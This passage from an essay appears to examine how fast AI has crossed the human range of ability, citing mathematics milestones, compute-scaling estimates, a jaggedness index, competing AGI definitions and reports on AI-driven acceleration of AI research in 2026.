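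Scores on ADeLe, a battery of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, support Greenblatt's view of progress between models. ADeLe rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's score on a dimension is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Among 21 language models, the best scores rose over time in nearly straight lines on almost every group of dimensions. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, models passed 13-to-14-year-old students at about the top fifth between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and the lines didn't flatten at that level.

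ADeLe's levels of knowledge run from elementary school through middle school, high school and university to graduate study. Nobody has shown that those steps are equal, so the straightness of the lines is weak evidence. The dates are stronger evidence. By 2024–2025 the best models had the knowledge needed for most graduate-level questions, so they covered in a year or two what takes a student about a decade. However, a system trained on huge amounts of text should acquire knowledge more easily than other abilities, and all the questions were text-only.

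### The crossing in mathematics

Mathematics compares better with chess because it has recognized levels of human achievement up to the top. The ADeLe comparison with students, which used questions from an international mathematics and science test, puts the start of the crossing around 2023 or 2024. According to a timeline by the project behind Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school students. Two AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

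Mathematical research came next. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In September 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids and was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. That month Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the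 Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

Working with Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he released on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

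In about three years, AI thus went from the level of a good eighth-grader to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859. The last part, from Olympiad gold to the proof, took 16 months. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put a proof around 2035, and in July its forecast had been in the 2040s (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Those forecasters knew about the Olympiad medals, so they had in effect assumed that AI would take a decade or more to get from the level of the best students to that of the best mathematicians.

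The crossing was therefore more than ten times as fast as in chess, though much slower than the days or weeks that Shlegeris remembered from MIRI. Two features of the case limit how far it generalizes. First, Alpöge did some of the work. He says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Second, a computer can check a proof, so AI depends less on human examples in mathematics and, on Ruthenis's explanation, should cross the human range quickly there. Yudkowsky, in a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything that developers can definitely test, including the improvement of AI. There is less reason to expect them to work as well for running a company or raising a child.

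### An estimate in training compute

Another way to measure the width of the human range is to estimate how much more computation it would take to train an AI at the top of the range than one in the middle. tickybob (2025) attempted this in a LessWrong post, *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). The estimate treats neurons as if they were a language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

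Neuron counts in the human cortex have a standard deviation of 10% to 17% of the average. Brain volume, used as a proxy for neuron count, accounts for 5% to 15% of the variation in intelligence test scores. The estimate is based on the assumption that neurons account for all of this variation. With the 5% figure, the standard deviation of neuron counts would then have to be 1/√0.05, or 4.47, times as large to produce the same spread of intelligence, which raises it from 17% to 76%. The smartest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and so would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the average number of effective neurons. A language model with six times the parameters needs about six times the training data, and so 36 times the compute.

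The training compute of leading models has recently grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate a factor of 36 takes about 2.4 years. If better algorithms are included, so that effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes about 19 months. But the answer is sensitive to the inputs:

| Assumption | Parameters | Compute | Years at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| tickybob's figures | 6 times | 36 times | 2.4 |
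| Neuron counts vary by 10%, volume explains 15% | 2.7 times | 7 times | 1.3 |
| tickybob's figures, but factors multiply | 140 times | 20,000 times | 6.6 |

The last row follows up an objection from the commenter niplav. The estimate assumes that the ingredients of intelligence add up, which produces a bell curve. If they multiply, so that a serious weakness in one undermines all the others, effective neuron counts have a long upper tail and the genius is much further away. tickybob replied that intelligence test scores follow a bell curve, but Mo Putera, another commenter, pointed out that this is because test publishers adjust the scores to fit one.

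Another sign that the bell curve is wrong here is that it gives about one person in eleven fewer than zero effective neurons. With a standard deviation of 76%, this happens to anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below the average. The model therefore can't represent the village idiot, and it covers only the upper half of the range in Yudkowsky's drawing.

Raphael Roche raised the more basic objection that a language model has the same number of parameters before training, when it can do nothing, as afterward. What people know and how their neurons connect may matter much more than how many neurons they have, and converting those differences into extra neurons doesn't show that extra parameters would reproduce them. tickybob calls the estimate a toy and thinks the assumption that brains scale like language models is probably wrong. AI took roughly three years to cross the human range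 in mathematics, which falls within the table's range, but this is weak evidence for the estimate because developers changed their training methods during those years as well as adding compute.

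## Why uneven abilities leave no single human level, and what that does to forecasts

AI crossed the human range in mathematics in about three years, but its other abilities haven't kept pace. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published six weeks before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, describes a test of whether leading models could invent a new method for training AI. Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, compared the models' inventions with a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. A published method is a high standard, since most research ideas fail and few of the failures are published. The models therefore fell short of researchers who had succeeded, but not necessarily of a typical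 researcher with the same budget.

Jaggedness is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs sharply from the human pattern. People are uneven too, but their skills tend to go together, so someone who wins medals for mathematics can almost certainly do a ten-year-old's homework. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

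Examples of surprising AI mistakes go out of date quickly. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when the user asked for exactly 269. A commenter tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Another commenter pointed out that people would also struggle to speak exactly 269 words without counting. We can't conclude from a mistake that an AI is below human level unless we know how well people do at the same task.

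Some of the unevenness probably comes from training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit training by trial and error. Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The evidence that WeirdML differs from the other three is weak, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

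### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they calculate how far the model is from the average person, in human standard deviations:

*z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation*

They count anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3, so that one enormous superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the *z* scores across all *N* tasks:

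*J = √[Σ(z − mean z)² ÷ N]*

A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse. The highest possible index is 3, for a model at the upper limit on half the tasks and the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, apply the method to two of the company's models:

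| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| *z* in mathematics | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| *z* in visual reasoning | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far from its mean of 0.49 on both tasks, although that mean makes it look slightly better than a person. Its index of 1.50 is the distance from the mean to each score. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, and it was less jagged because it improved more in visual reasoning.

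Morris and colleagues present these numbers only as an illustration. Two tasks are far too few, and the human samples aren't comparable. The mathematics scores come from a contest for strong high-school students, and the visual reasoning scores come from a broader group of adults. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's index to 2.01 and Gemini 3 Pro's to 1.26.

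The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 1.57 above it in visual reasoning, so any model with two perfect scores gets an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the top in mathematics and had far more room to improve in visual reasoning. Some of the apparent smoothing may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

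### Three dates for one milestone

Suppose an AI has three skills that each improve by 10 points a year, and that a human expert scores 100 on each.

| Year | Mathematics | Programming | Management | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 2030 | 140 | 110 | 50 | 100 |
| 2035 | 190 | 160 | 100 | 150 |

Human-level AI arrives in 2026 if one expert-level skill is enough, in 2030 if the average has to reach expert level, and in 2035 if every skill does. Three forecasters could give these three dates while agreeing on what the AI will be able to do each year. By 2035 the AI exceeds experts in mathematics by as much as it fell short of them in management in 2026, so "human-level" describes it poorly.

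The 2030 date also depends on how many points of management are worth one point of mathematics, which is the problem of choosing a scale again. The other two dates don't, because they only require comparing the AI with an expert at each skill. But the 2035 date depends on the list of skills. A forecast for "every task" is a forecast for whichever task turns out to be hardest, so adding a fourth skill could delay the date but never bring it forward.

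The time between the first and last dates is the gap between the AI's best and worst skills divided by the speed of progress. Here the gap is 90 points, so the dates are nine years apart at 10 points a year and three years apart at 30. If management improved by 5 points a year because its results are hard to check, it would reach 100 in 2044, when mathematics would be at 280.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AI's uneven progress has made the differences between definitions of AGI matter more. If AI had progressed smoothly from preschooler to high-school student to PhD graduate, she writes, it would have met the various definitions at roughly the same time. She compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" that is a useful landmark from a distance but not from inside. Today's AI is inside the cloud, since it meets some definitions and falls well short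 of others. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think current systems are "generally intelligent" by reasonable standards, once we set aside confusions and biases in favor of humans. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made a similar claim in 2023, comparing language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose even though later machines were far better.

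Chen and colleagues rely on three ascending levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at an Olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that leading models had met the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because few humans reach it. The Riemann Hypothesis proof nine months later is a good candidate for the third, although Levent Alpöge contributed some of the ideas.

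The argument is strong against anyone who demands more of a machine than of a person. A person doesn't need to win an Olympiad medal to count as intelligent. But we can infer a lot about a person who does win one, because human skills are correlated. Mitchell's point is that AI skills often aren't, so we can infer less about an AI's other abilities from a few outstanding ones than we could about a person's. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and questions whether they are asking a good question. The slip matters for forecasting because a system can be general enough to count as intelligent without being able to replace skilled workers, and Todd's defense of the milestone is about replacing workers.

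### Uneven abilities and takeoff

Jaggedness makes it unclear when takeoff starts. If superintelligence means 200 points in the example above, the AI's average reaches it in 2040 and its weakest skill in 2045. Takeoff lasts five years if we count from when the last skill reaches expert level to when the average reaches 200, but 19 years if we count from when the first skill reaches expert level to when the last reaches 200. People could therefore call the same progress fast or slow.

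Jaggedness could also change how fast AI improves. An AI can speed up AI research before its capability floor, the level it reaches even on its weakest tasks, is near human level. Morris and colleagues note that the engineering needed to run experiments slows much of machine-learning research. An AI that was excellent at programming could remove some of that delay even if it had no good research ideas of its own. If it also scheduled experiments well and made better use of existing chips, the effect would resemble buying more chips. Forecasts that tracked only the floor might miss this acceleration.

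An AI's weakest skills could hold back everything else. A discussion under a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa of METR applies Amdahl's law. If coding is half of researchers' work and the rest can't go any faster, instant coding would at most double their output. Another participant reported that cheaper code had let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

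Google DeepMind's experience supports the second view. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) added that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That percentage doesn't measure how much human time remained, since one change might need a minute's approval and another a week of design. Google's internal index of AI capability is better evidence, and it had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited more computing power and organizational investment.

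The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone. AI could help greatly with parts of the research without significantly accelerating the whole. The lab might also have sped up after it gathered the evidence for the October report. The report is better evidence because it assessed the question directly, while the interview included no measurement of the effect.

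METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled points the other way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. Their estimate covers well-specified tasks and is relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 40% of the current pace, because the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase.

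The doubling warrants caution for two reasons. METR's main measurement, a benchmark index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. And METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, AI can speed up research well before it can do all of it. In the same autumn, the best models that Owen and Bye tested achieved only 15% of the gain from one human invention. It's harder to tell whether the acceleration will continue. If half the work can't go any faster, research can at most double in speed, so a doubling could be the start of a rapid takeoff or close to the most that better coding can provide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*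 (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

### Replacing the human level

Toner recommends naming the specific ability expected to change the world. Her suggestions include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need people to supply its energy or chips. Both are better targets for a forecast than AGI because it is clear what is supposed to happen and why it would matter. Another of her suggestions, AI as adaptable as humans, has some of the same ambiguity as AGI, since people differ in how quickly they learn and each person learns some skills faster than other skills.

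Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Such an AI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks.

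Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human abilities are a poor target because evolution specialized us for survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary software. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have too little of all three to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

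They are right about the fraction, but a forecast of human-level AI needs only a list of human tasks and a standard for doing them, so it doesn't require humans to be universal. Their own definition also relies on humans, and it sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because the system has to be able to exceed people at everything people do. Speed of learning could be as uneven as performance. A system might learn a new branch of mathematics in an hour but take years to learn to manage a hospital.

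Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to beat general ones. They cite the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But most possible problems never arise, so the theorem doesn't show that a system has to sacrifice much to be good at the ones people care about. They could answer that general models often specialize internally, by sending different questions to different parts of the network, but then their prediction has little bearing on whether one system can do many jobs.

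Morris and colleagues keep AGI but define its levels by the capability floor, with jaggedness as a separate measure of the peaks above it. This fits Todd's point that an AI remains a tool as long as its user has to supply what it lacks. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are more likely to complement workers, whose skills are valuable wherever the AI is weak, while smoother ones might replace workers rapidly once they become cheap enough. They also think high peaks could transform society long before the floor reaches human level, so a forecast of when the floor will reach that level doesn't predict when the effects will arrive.

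With a floor, a single bad skill can also keep an AI from counting as human-level. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying to AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, expects even very capable AIs to keep some weaknesses that look incredibly dumb to us. He thinks they will learn to work around many of these, just as people turn on the lights instead of learning to see in the dark. If he is right, an AI could have enormous influence while its weakest skill stayed below human level.

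### Whether one scale is good enough

The newsletter AGI Friday defends the single scale as a harmless simplification. It quotes a parody paper which argues that machines can't become larger than humans, because "largeness" could mean height, volume or weight. Chimpanzees may be better than people at a few mental tasks, but people still decide whether chimpanzees survive. Similarly, AI could become more capable than humanity overall even if nobody could identify the day it happened.

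This is a good answer to the claim that jaggedness makes superintelligence impossible. A whale is larger than a person by any measure. But forecasts of human-level AI concern cases more like a python, which may be larger than a person in length but not in weight. The newsletter's proposed definition, that AGI arrives when we can no longer find anything AI does worse than people, would give the latest of the three dates.

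A commenter on the LessWrong post made a more specific defense. They accepted that one number is a poor guide to what current models can do, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. The different definitions would then give similar dates, and a single scale would work well enough to show the overall trend. In the example with three skills, AI would have to improve by more than 18 points a year for this to happen.

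The prediction is clearly false for machines in general, which surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s. It is more plausible for language models. Toner notes that ChatGPT was below human level in most ways when OpenAI released it in November 2022. If we count from then, the prediction is that AI will surpass people at almost everything, including inventing new training methods, by November 2027. Even if it does, the spread will matter to anyone making decisions in those years. Five years is barely visible on a graph that runs from mice to superintelligence, but AI took less time than that to get from eighth-grade mathematics to the Riemann Hypothesis.
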